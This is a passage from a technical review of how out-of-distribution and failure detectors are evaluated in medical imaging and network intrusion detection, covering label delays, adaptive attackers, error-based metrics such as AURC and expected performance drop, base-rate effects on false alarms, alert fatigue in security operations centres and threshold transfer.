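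The tests above leave out this delay. DRMD receives up to 400 correct labels for retraining at the end of each month. Berruz Chungata and colleagues retrain on 30 labelled samples and then classify the next 20 from the same batch. Barrett and colleagues knew which traffic was malicious because they launched the attacks themselves. FARM finds clusters without labels, but someone has to decide whether a cluster is a new family or a variant of an old one. With realistic delays, all these systems would adapt later than their tests suggest.

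Labels can also be wrong. McFadden and colleagues count an app as malware if at least four of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flag it. If fewer than four flag a malicious app, the test counts it as benign and penalises any detector that flags it. The score therefore measures agreement with antivirus software, which may be least reliable on new malware. For FARM, the difficulty is labelling which malware family a sample belongs to. Guldemir and colleagues acknowledge that antivirus vendors and human experts often label samples inconsistently. A disagreement over names can make a correct classification count as a missed new family.

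Ordering samples by time also requires reliable dates. Kalný and colleagues discarded about 10% of their samples because the date inside the file was inconsistent with its first submission to VirusTotal. Berruz Chungata and colleagues used the date of last modification and removed only dates in the wrong format or outside the years 2000 to 2025. Their earliest sample of one Android family is dated 1 January 2005, more than three years before the first Android phone went on sale. A wrong date can put a sample from after the training period into the training set, which ordering by time is meant to prevent.

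### Attackers respond to detectors

Tests on past malware cannot put an upper limit on a detector's future miss rate, because malware authors choose what they send and revise it when defences improve. A disease, by contrast, does not change because a hospital has installed a detector. Suppose a detector misses 5% of past malware. That rate depends on the mix of programs that past attackers used. If attackers discover which of their programs get through and send only those, the miss rate approaches 100%, even though the detector has not changed.

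Testing a detector on samples in date order captures some of the ways malware authors adapt to defences, because the later samples come from authors who were responding to the defences of their time. It cannot show how authors would respond to a new detector, because that detector did not exist when they wrote the samples.

Attackers may also target how a system adapts. Kuppa and Le-Khac warn that most research on concept drift treats change as natural, even though an attacker can cause it deliberately. If a system retrains on incoming data, whoever supplies that data has some influence over what it learns, so frequent retraining is not automatically safer.

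Matejek and colleagues say their claims for SAFE-NID do not cover attackers who adapt to the system, and Barrett and colleagues list resistance to attackers among FIRCE's open problems. Saul and colleagues argue that malware authors can change a file's form more easily than its behaviour, because the program still has to do its harmful work. This is a good reason to expect a detector based on behaviour to last longer than one based on form, but samples from 2020 cannot show how attackers would respond to a system published in 2026.

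## Which inputs should a detector be required to flag?

A detector should flag an input when acting on the primary model's answer could do harm. Most tests instead give it credit for flagging inputs that differ from the training data. These criteria often pick out different inputs. For example, FARM, the malware detector described above, would have correctly classified more than half of the samples from known families that it flagged. Those flags count as successes if the detector is meant to notice change, even though they would be false alarms for a detector meant to catch mistakes.

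### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

An input can be unlike the training data, the primary model can be wrong about it, and the wrong answer can be dangerous. These are three different properties, as some typical cases show:

| Input | Unlike the training data? | Is the primary model wrong? | Dangerous if nobody checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from a new scanner on which diagnosis stays accurate | Yes | No more often than usual | No more than usual |
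| Scan showing a disease absent from training | Yes, though perhaps only slightly | It has no label for the disease | Yes, if the disease needs treatment |
| Familiar but ambiguous scan | No | Quite possibly | Yes, if one of the possible diagnoses is serious |
| Traffic after a harmless software update | Yes | Only if it labels the traffic malicious | Rarely, unless an alarm shuts something down |
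| New attack that resembles normal traffic | Barely | Yes, if it labels the attack benign | Yes |

A detector that measures distance from the training data may not flag an ambiguous scan, because the training set may contain hundreds of scans like it. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a model can be very uncertain about a familiar scan because two classes overlap. They therefore argue that measuring uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs are separate tasks, although researchers often use the same methods for both.

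An accuracy figure counts all errors equally, but whether an error is dangerous depends on what people do with the answer. If a skin classifier confuses two harmless kinds of mole, the patient needs no treatment either way, but if it labels a melanoma benign, the patient may go untreated and die.

An unfamiliar input may also cause no error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a model that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. They call an input that could make the model fail a "data threat", and note that the model may still produce a correct output. They add that some failures come from faults that don't appear in the input, so no check on the input could catch them.

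### Should a detector flag a change in appearance?

Researchers mostly agree that a detector should flag a new disease, but they disagree about covariate shift, where a known class appears in an unfamiliar form. OpenOOD's "full-spectrum" tests penalise a detector for flagging these inputs. The reasoning is that a good classifier should recognise a drawing of a cat as a cat, so a detector that rejects the drawing makes the classifier less useful.

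Gutbrod and colleagues reply that this mixes two questions, how well the classifier generalises and how well the detector identifies change, and that researchers should study them separately. They also argue that medicine is a special case because training data is often scarce or restricted for privacy reasons, so a classifier that works on every scanner may not be achievable. Detecting the unfamiliar scanner may then help more than trying to make the classifier work on it.

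This is a good argument for flagging some covariate shifts, but it doesn't show which ones. In their main results, Gutbrod and colleagues give each classifier's F1 score only for ordinary images, so a reader can't tell whether the Alzheimer's classifier made more mistakes on scans from the withheld scanner, or whether a detector that flagged all of those scans would have prevented any mistakes.

Anthony and colleagues have more direct evidence. Their skin classifier lost accuracy on photographs with ink, about 20 points for purple ink, and they conclude that a detector should flag such photographs.

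If ink lowered accuracy by 20 points, from 85% to 65%, flagging 100 inked photographs would stop 35 wrong diagnoses but also hold up 65 correct ones. The ink may not cause the whole drop, because doctors might be more likely to draw on lesions that are hard to diagnose. Across ink colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how well Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, and that figure is very imprecise because there were so few colours.

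There is also no natural point at which a change in appearance becomes large enough to flag. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. At a factor of 2, the photographs look different, but the classifier still gets four out of five right. A benchmark that labels them all OOD requires a detector to reject even the photographs the classifier gets right, while labeling them all in-distribution ignores the extra mistakes caused by brightening.

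A hospital can decide whether a detector should flag scans from a new scanner by measuring its diagnostic model's accuracy on a labelled sample of them. If the model stays accurate, the hospital can add those scans to the detector's reference data to stop the flags. If accuracy falls, the flags are useful. The hospital has no such sample when the scanner first arrives, so flagging its scans is the cautious choice. How long the hospital can keep doing that depends on how many flags its staff can review.

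### Contextual shift

Hong and colleagues think that "covariate shift" covers too much. They imagine a classifier that distinguishes lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. It is then given two images from patients with lung opacity, an X-ray with poor contrast and a CT slice. Both count as covariate shift under the usual definition, because the diagnosis is among the classifier's labels. But the poor X-ray still has many of the features the classifier learned, and the classifier may well get it right, whereas the CT slice is a different kind of image.

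They therefore add a third category and sort seven ways in which medical images can differ:

| Kind of shift | What differs from the training images |
|---|---|
| Contextual | Type of scan, part of the body |
| Semantic | Class of the target, such as a new disease |
| Covariate | Viewing angle, image quality, scanning protocol and processing, patient group |

A contextual shift usually comes from a human mistake or an attack, and Hong and colleagues want the detector to reject such inputs "without any hesitation". For covariate shift, they recommend training on varied images so that the model learns to handle such variation, but their definition of OOD detection still includes images that look different enough from the training data. Their examples include a child's chest X-ray given to a model trained on adult X-rays.

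They also limit what counts as semantic shift when the primary model outlines structures in a scan. A model trained to outline COVID-19 lesions may be given scans with bacterial pneumonia lesions, which are a new class, but a model that outlines livers will never be given a new class of liver, so the category isn't useful for that model.

Gutbrod and colleagues agree that the older scheme fits medicine poorly, but object that the new one does not account for some semantic shifts, such as those between species. Some of their tissue slides come from dogs. The closest entry in the table is "patient group", which would make a dog's tumour a covariate shift, but they think the difference involves more than appearance. They keep the older scheme, except that they count a difference in context as near-OOD if it is large enough that one would expect the classifier to be unreliable.

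That rule defines OOD partly by the errors researchers expect the classifier to make, rather than errors they measure. Hong and colleagues' own polyp images show that expected and actual errors can differ. The images come from the bowel, which is the wrong context for a model trained on gallbladder operations. Yet few of them contain an instrument, so an answer of "No-Instrument" is usually correct. Their claim that contextual shift inevitably makes a prediction meaningless is therefore too strong, if "meaningless" means wrong. A hospital would still want to know that someone had sent a bowel examination to a gallbladder model, because a correct answer would be luck and the next one may be wrong.

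### Judging a detector by the errors it prevents

Guérin and colleagues would stop asking whether an input is OOD. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, they define the model's scope as

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

A perfect detector accepts every input in $D_f$, the set of inputs the model handles correctly, and rejects all others. Some researchers argue that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this task, because even a perfect OOD detector makes the system less useful by rejecting unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, and less safe by accepting familiar inputs that the model gets wrong.

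Whether an input is in scope depends on the model. If a hospital replaces its classifier, some scans move into scope and others move out, so the detector should flag a different set of scans, even though the labels in an ordinary OOD benchmark stay the same. Even the training data can contain out-of-scope inputs, since, as *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out, classifiers are rarely perfect on the examples they learned from. Guérin and colleagues found that detectors improved when fitted without these misclassified examples.

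The change of definition can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared the maximum softmax probability with GradNorm, a detector based on the gradients of the classifier's loss, using one ImageNet classifier and four sets of OOD photographs. The softmax score's miss rate was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all ordinary photographs counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. The softmax score gives low confidence to many photographs that the classifier gets wrong, which counts against it in the conventional test.

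Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, built the FD-Shifts benchmark on the same principle. They complain that researchers promise OOD detectors will catch a classifier's failures, then test something else. The benchmark covers ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. Its data includes everyday photographs, wildlife camera images and tissue slides.

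They score each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier gets one of five images wrong, and we lower the threshold to accept one more image at a time, starting with the highest-confidence image. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20%, which average 4%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%, which average 46%.

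An AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones would also measure this, but a developer can raise it by making the classifier worse. A training method that adds many obvious mistakes gives the detector easy cases to catch, whereas AURC penalizes those mistakes. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ConfidNet, a network trained to predict whether the classifier is right, separated errors from correct answers better than the softmax score averaged over runs with random dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout method had the better AURC.

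No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of shifts. Methods designed for OOD detection did best on new classes that looked very different from the training images, but not on subtler changes. For a vision transformer tested on tissue slides that differed from those in training, the softmax score had a lower (better) AURC than Mahalanobis distance, 6.3% compared with 9.5%. This fits the earlier results on skin and breast images, where Mahalanobis distance was better at finding artefacts and the softmax score was better at finding wrong diagnoses.

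The softmax score isn't a safe default either. With a smaller convolutional network, ConfidNet did slightly better on the same slides (13.2% against 14.3%), and averaging over dropout runs raised the transformer's AURC to 30.4%. Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can hurt the softmax score's performance. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident classifier produces many that round to exactly 1, so the detector can't rank them. On CIFAR-10 with the transformer, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. Some published comparisons may therefore have made the softmax score look worse than it is.

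### Expected performance drop

Counting errors does not suit segmentation models, because an outline of an organ or tumour can be partly right. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that weights each missed scan by how badly the model outlined it. The same team devised the brightness-histogram detector described earlier.

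They set the threshold so that at least 95% of ordinary scans pass. If $S_0$ is the model's average score on ordinary scans, such as its Dice coefficient, and $S(x,y)$ is its score on an OOD scan $x$ with the correct outline $y$, the expected performance drop is

$$\text{EPD} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[(S_0 - S(x,y)) \cdot a(x)\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is 1 if the detector accepts the scan and 0 if it flags it. Lower is better. A detector could reach zero by flagging everything, but the 95% rule prevents that.

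Suppose $S_0$ is 0.80 and four OOD scans have Dice coefficients of 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.10. The drops are 0, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, so the EPD without a detector is 1.05/4, or 0.26. A detector that flags the two well-outlined scans lowers the EPD only to 0.25, while one that flags the two badly outlined scans lowers it to 0.01. Both detectors have a miss rate of 50%.

Vasiliuk and colleagues used models that outline lung nodules on CT and a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve on MRI. The table gives averages over five kinds of shift for CT and six for MRI, with AUROC in per cent:

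| Detector | CT: AUROC | CT: EPD (Dice) | MRI: AUROC | MRI: EPD (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.38 | – | 0.05 |
| Brightness histogram | 89 | 0.16 | 100 | 0.00 |
| Generalised ODIN | 83 | 0.23 | 89 | 0.06 |
| MOOD 2022 winner | 68 | 0.15 | 64 | 0.03 |
| Entropy of the output | 66 | 0.29 | 47 | −0.01 |

On MRI, generalised ODIN has a high AUROC but is no better than having no detector. Entropy is worse than chance at recognising OOD scans, yet it has the best (lowest) EPD because it accepts many unfamiliar scans that the model outlines well. A rival team had found the winner of the MOOD challenge close to chance on CT, but it has the lowest EPD on CT.

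However, a flagged scan adds nothing to the EPD, even if the model outlined it perfectly, so the measure doesn't penalize unnecessary flags. On MRI scans from a different scanner, the model's average Dice coefficient was only 0.03 lower than on ordinary scans. The histogram detector flagged nearly all of them and got an EPD of 0.00, a better score than it would have got by accepting them. Few hospitals would send every scan from a new machine for review to gain 0.03 in Dice. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that the histogram method would be better if it filtered out only the badly outlined scans, but that change would barely improve its EPD. Researchers should therefore also report the share of OOD scans each detector flags.

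The ranking also depends on what counts as good performance. When Vasiliuk and colleagues replaced the Dice coefficient with the number of false nodules per CT scan, the MOOD winner fell from first to sixth of the seven detectors, and a detector based on disagreement within an ensemble of models rose from sixth to first. A radiotherapy team that needs accurate outlines and a screening programme trying to avoid needless biopsies could reasonably choose different detectors. Of the measures in this section, this one comes closest to measuring danger because it requires someone to decide which kind of mistake matters.

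### When nobody can score the error

Judging a detector by whether it flags the model's errors requires a correct answer for each input, and some of the most important inputs don't have one. Vasiliuk and colleagues chose segmentation partly for this reason. They argue that there is no defined way to score a classifier's answer when the input belongs to a class it doesn't know, whereas a segmentation model can treat anything new as background. Guérin and colleagues would count every answer on a new class as wrong, which gives a score but treats all those answers as equally wrong.

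Even that rule fails for classifiers that check a list of findings. A chest X-ray model with no label for a collapsed lung can miss one and still get all of its labels right. A network traffic classifier that outputs only "benign" or "malicious" avoids this problem, because the correct label for any new attack is "malicious".

Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for new classes. They remove the misclassified ordinary images from that part of the test so that the score reflects how well a method finds the new class. This is sensible, but it brings back a version of the OOD test they criticise.

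For other inputs, it is unclear whether a detector should flag them. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog once it is almost white. Zhu and colleagues use dataset labels as a proxy for what people expect the model to output, which works for clear photographs. But two radiologists may expect different outputs for an ambiguous scan, and the detector's evaluation score then depends on whose label the dataset recorded.

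An error-based score can also count a lucky answer as a success. If someone sends a head scan to a model that detects lung nodules and the model outlines nothing, it has made no false detections, even though the scan went to the wrong model and nobody has examined the head.

Dario and colleagues separate three monitors. One checks whether an input meets the intended operating conditions, an OOD monitor looks for inputs that meet those conditions but fall outside the training distribution, and an error monitor looks for signs that the model is failing. In a hospital, the first monitor could reject anything that is not a frontal chest X-ray of an adult, regardless of the model's prediction. Researchers could test the OOD monitor on diseases withheld from training, and the error monitor on labelled scans from new scanners and on ambiguous cases.

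None of these monitors is likely to catch the attack in the last row of the first table, because it meets the operating conditions, lies close to the training data, and may get a confident answer of "benign". A security team can fairly require a detector to flag this attack, but the detector may need information from outside the traffic record, such as logs from the affected computer.

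## How many false alarms would a detector raise in use?

A detector with excellent test results can still raise six false alarms for every correct flag in a hospital, and thousands for every correct flag on a busy network. The number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. AUROC measures how often the detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so it is the same whether one input in two is OOD or one in a million.

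### The share of flags that are correct

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are OOD, $m$ the miss rate and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate. Of $N$ inputs, $\pi N$ are OOD, and the detector flags a share $1-m$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are ordinary, and it flags a share $\alpha$ of those. The share of flags that are correct is therefore

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

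Two examples with invented numbers show how much $\pi$ matters. Suppose 1% of a hospital's 10,000 scans are OOD, and its detector flags 80% of them and 5% of the other scans. It raises 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so about 14% of its flags are correct.

Suppose that 100 of 10 million network flows belong to a new attack, and a detector catches 95% of them with the same 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 95 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones, so only about one flag in 5,000 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to catch the same 95 flows with only 95 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 105,000.

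A developer could not predict this from the AUROC. If the scores of ordinary and OOD inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the hospital's detector has an AUROC of 96% and the network's has 99%. The detector with the higher AUROC has by far the lower share of correct flags. Raising its threshold reduces the false alarms, but also the number of attack flows it catches:

| False-alarm rate | Attack flows caught, of 100 | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
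|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 105,000 | 16 | 95 | 15% |
| 1 in 1.7 million | 6 | 6 | 50% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves this far from the average, so another detector with an AUROC of 99% could do much better or worse at these thresholds.

In the medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues reported earlier, ViM flagged 49% of ordinary images when set to catch 95% of near-OOD ones, and the maximum softmax probability flagged 92%. By the same calculation, if 1% of images were OOD, 1.9% of ViM's flags would be correct and 1.0% of the softmax detector's, which is about the same as picking images at random.

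In Woodland and colleagues' liver scans from Houston Methodist, failures occurred at a real-world frequency, with 7 bad outlines in 352 scans. A detector set to catch all seven would have raised about 117 false alarms, so about 6% of its flags would have been correct.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging evidence without considering how rare the thing it points to is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

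He then applies the arithmetic to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are correct. If it catches all of them but has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct.

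It is harder to establish how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He concludes that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. A detector could therefore fail even where staff have time to check every alarm, because they may stop taking them seriously.

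Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors, which are the systems most similar to OOD detectors, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best systems that matched traffic against descriptions of known attacks came close to the requirement, but in one large test their detection rates fell sharply on unknown attacks. Their false alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspects this was because the ordinary traffic had hardly changed between training and testing.

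He acknowledges that his frequencies are subjective. The required rate also depends on what counts as one event, since a detector that scores packets makes many more decisions a day than one that scores flows. But the argument still holds when the numbers change. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the rarity of attacks as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

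### How many alerts do security teams already receive?

A new detector's flags would join a queue of alerts from other tools. Companies usually send these alerts to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones to investigate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one such centre at an American supercomputing institute. The centre's nine staff received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from 2018 to 2022, though from 2020 software handled some of them automatically.

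The researchers could link only 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. The network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The institute lets outside researchers connect from anywhere in the world, so a company with a closed network might see a different mix.

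Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The figure in the title is one interviewee's estimate, and the researchers found that it mostly reflected benign triggers. For example, a security firm's customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an SQL injection alarm.

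OOD detectors are likely to add many alerts about harmless activity, such as the use of new backup software, and a benchmark might count these alerts as successes.

Estimates of how many alerts a security team receives each day vary widely. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% of respondents received fewer than 5,000 a day, while a few at large companies received more than 100,000. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a median of about 100 a day and nearly 1,000 in the largest organisations, but also reports of well over 10,000. Some of this variation is probably due to differences in what people count, since one system may combine hundreds of raw alerts into a single case. If the 10 million flows in the illustration were one day's traffic, the detector's 500,000 false alarms would overwhelm a team used to any of these volumes.

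Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that two thirds of teams cannot keep pace and that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. An uninvestigated alert has the same effect as a miss. If a detector flags 95% of an attack's flows and analysts check a random half of the flags, they see about 47.5% of those flows.

### Why a threshold may not transfer

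A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate at one hospital can give a different rate at another. Suppose the scores of ordinary scans at the first hospital are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of them. If a different scanner at the second hospital raises every score by 0.5, the same threshold flags 13% of ordinary scans, and if it raises them by 1, the threshold flags 26%. In 9,900 ordinary scans, a 26% rate produces about 2,600 false alarms, compared with 495 at the first hospital.

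The scores could also fall. If they drop by 0.5, the false-alarm rate is only 1.6%, and staff may think the detector is working better even if it is missing more OOD scans because their scores have dropped too.

Such changes can be large, as when Corsini and Yang's detectors rejected more than 70% of the benign traffic from a second network.

A hospital or security team can correct much of this by resetting the threshold on its own recent data, without labelled OOD examples. If the sample contains a few OOD inputs, the threshold will be slightly too high. A target false-alarm rate of 1 in 105,000 is much harder to meet, since a team would need hundreds of thousands of benign flows even to check the rate.

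Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the threshold as "an important hyperparameter rather than an afterthought". A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses, so on this view a detector is incomplete without a threshold. They criticize benchmarks for often adjusting the threshold separately for each set of OOD images, which nobody can do once the detector is in use. They recommend choosing one threshold from ordinary data, or from OOD data kept out of the final test, and applying it to every test set.

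ODIN's error rates depended heavily on the threshold, though its AUROC did not change. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it missed 50.9% of house numbers, as reported earlier. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead used a threshold that gave equal error rates on a separate set of OOD photographs, the miss rate fell to 17.0%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 19.6%.

They also propose a measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards detectors whose performance changes little when the threshold moves. With scores scaled from 0 to 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds:

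$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big(\alpha(\lambda) + m(\lambda)\big)\, d\lambda = \frac{1 + \bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}.$$

The second form follows because the area under each error curve depends only on one group's mean score, $\bar{S}_{\text{ID}}$ for ordinary inputs and $\bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}$ for OOD ones. A lower AUTC is better. But false alarms come from the few ordinary inputs with extreme scores, which barely affect the mean, so AUTC does not solve the problem of rare attacks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend also reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold. They tested only on everyday photographs, so they did not measure what happens when a threshold set at one hospital or network is used at another.

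### What do a miss and a false alarm cost?

The right threshold also depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss, $C_F$ the cost of a needless review, and $p$ the probability that a particular input is OOD given its score. Flagging the input is worthwhile if $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, or

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If missing one OOD input is as bad as 99 needless reviews, any input with more than a 1% chance of being OOD is worth flagging.

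In the hospital illustration, suppose the staff can review only 100 flags instead of 575. With bell-shaped scores, raising the threshold to produce 100 flags gives about 47 correct flags and 53 false ones. The share of correct flags rises from 14% to 47%, but missed scans rise from 20 to 53. The lower threshold is still better if a missed scan does more harm than about 14 needless reviews and the hospital can find the staff to review all 575 flags.

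The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the hospital uses the primary model. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, a false alarm may only mean ignoring the model's answer. If the model clears some scans without a radiologist, each false alarm adds a full reading and may delay another patient's diagnosis. A miss is most dangerous in this second case, because nobody looks at the scan. The harm from a miss also varies with the disease, so a single value of $C_M$ for all scans is a simplification.

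In security, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, or interrupts legitimate work if software blocks the traffic automatically. Checking 500,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take nearly 42,000 hours. A miss can let an intruder steal data or shut down a company, though another security tool may still detect the intruder. Counting the harm from misses per flow would be misleading, because a team that recognises one of an attack's 100 flows may be able to stop the rest.

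The person who decides whether to raise an alarm may be blamed for a missed threat but not have to deal with false alarms. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks. They described analysts who feared fines or looking incompetent if they missed something, and so passed almost anything suspicious on to the customer. The customer then had to deal with the extra alarms.

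False alarms can also make later misses more likely. Alahmadi and colleagues recount how attackers stole customers' card details from the retailer Target in 2013. New software had detected the malware, and one security centre passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that feature off. Many security centres avoid automatic action because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, the share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16% to 13% in a year (Lemon, 2025, *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*).

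### Grouping flags and reviewing only some of them

One attack can set off many alerts, so a team can save work by reviewing them together. Yang and colleagues describe an intruder who took over a database server and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. This produced about 1,100 alerts. The same server appeared in almost all of them, so an analyst could handle them as one case.

Grouping flags by device could also make the detector in the network illustration useful. If the 10 million flows come equally from 10,000 devices, a 5% false-alarm rate gives each device about 50 false flags. If these occur independently, nearly every device has between 30 and 70. A device that sent all 100 attack flows would have about 140 flags and stand out clearly. In practice, false flags also cluster, for example on a device with new software, so the contrast would be weaker. Grouping by device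 would not help if the attacker sent one flow from each of 100 devices.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a more elaborate version of this idea. They scored each alert by its severity, the number and variety of other alerts on the same machine or user account, and how rare and irregular that type of alert was. Analysts would then work down the ranked list until they ran out of time. Across eight datasets, the scores separated real attacks from false alarms with an average AUROC of 92%, compared with 72% for severity alone.

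This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training data, but most of the data came from test networks. AUROC also has the same weakness for ranking alerts as for OOD detection, because an analyst cannot tell from it how many false alarms come before the first real attack on the list.

Software can also close some alerts without involving a person. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes alerts it classifies as benign and passes on the critical ones. This approach suits an OOD detector's flags poorly, because past decisions may be a bad guide to an attack no analyst has seen. It would be safer to close only flags with a confirmed harmless cause, such as a scheduled software update, and to check a random sample of the closed flags.

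People may respond incorrectly even to the flags that reach them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases based on alarms from the analysts' own security centre. The analysts' decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. A flag that only marks an input as unusual gives an analyst little help with the decision or the explanation. It would help more if it also showed which features were unusual and which other flags came from the same device.

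A hospital could group flags by scanner. If a software update changes every image from one machine, a technician can investigate the machine once, so radiologists don't have to review hundreds of flags. But one of those scans may also show an unfamiliar disease, and the hospital could miss it by closing the whole group after fixing the scanner. The hospital would have to rerun the detector on the affected scans, with a threshold reset for the scanner's new images.

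## What should a study show before deployment?

A study should show how often the detector misses inputs it should flag and how often it flags ordinary ones, using a threshold fixed in advance and data from the place where the detector will run. It should then show that staff act correctly on the flags. No published hospital trial of an OOD detector appears to go this far. The closest study tested detectors on stored scans for a liver model already in use, and its best result is based on 18 failures.

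### Two sets of guidelines

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) gives guidelines for choosing a detector for hospital records. Its most useful idea is to build the OOD groups from patients excluded by the selection rules for the training data. The developer already has these patients' records, and the model was never meant to assess them. The paper suggests testing three kinds of patient: those outside a fixed criterion such as age, those outside a changeable criterion such as treatment, and those with a disease that is rare or absent in the training data. If too few excluded records exist, the developer can withhold a group from training.

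One study tested six OOD detectors on intensive-care records from Amsterdam. The primary task was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of leaving. Doctors would use such a prediction only when considering discharge, so the study treated each patient's last day in the unit as in-distribution and earlier days as OOD. Five of the six detectors did better the further a patient was from discharge, and a normalising flow was almost perfect at four to five days. This is a good test because the early and late records come from the same unit, and often from the same patients, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the hospital.

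Their test of a new disease is harder to interpret. The normalising flow had an AUROC of over 90% for detecting COVID-19 patients. But the public version of the Amsterdam records ends in 2016. If the training data ended then too, treatment and equipment had also changed for several years before the COVID-19 patients were admitted. Testing the flow on other patients admitted during the pandemic would have helped show whether it was detecting the disease or those changes.

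Zadorozhny and colleagues also recommend finding out which measurements contribute most to the highest scores and asking clinicians whether these make medical sense. Their advice to prefer density models is less well supported, because normalising flows, a type of density model, gave erratic results in later tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. Zadorozhny and colleagues do not settle how to choose a detector when different detectors do best on different tests.

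In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and in 73% the developers had used information that would not be available in practice. The papers cover many kinds of security system, from malware detection to finding bugs in code, but most of the pitfalls apply equally to OOD detectors.

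The table combines these recommendations with general guidance on medical AI and with inferences from the experiments described so far.

| Step | Error it exposes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and list the shifts | The detector finds changes that don't matter to its users | Both guideline papers |
| Fix the detector and its threshold | The developer has tuned them to the test data | Arp and colleagues |
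| Keep the shift types used for tuning out of the test | The detector works only on shifts it has examples of | Inference from the experiments |
| Test at new sites and on later data | The detector works only where and when it was built | Arp and colleagues, medical guidance |
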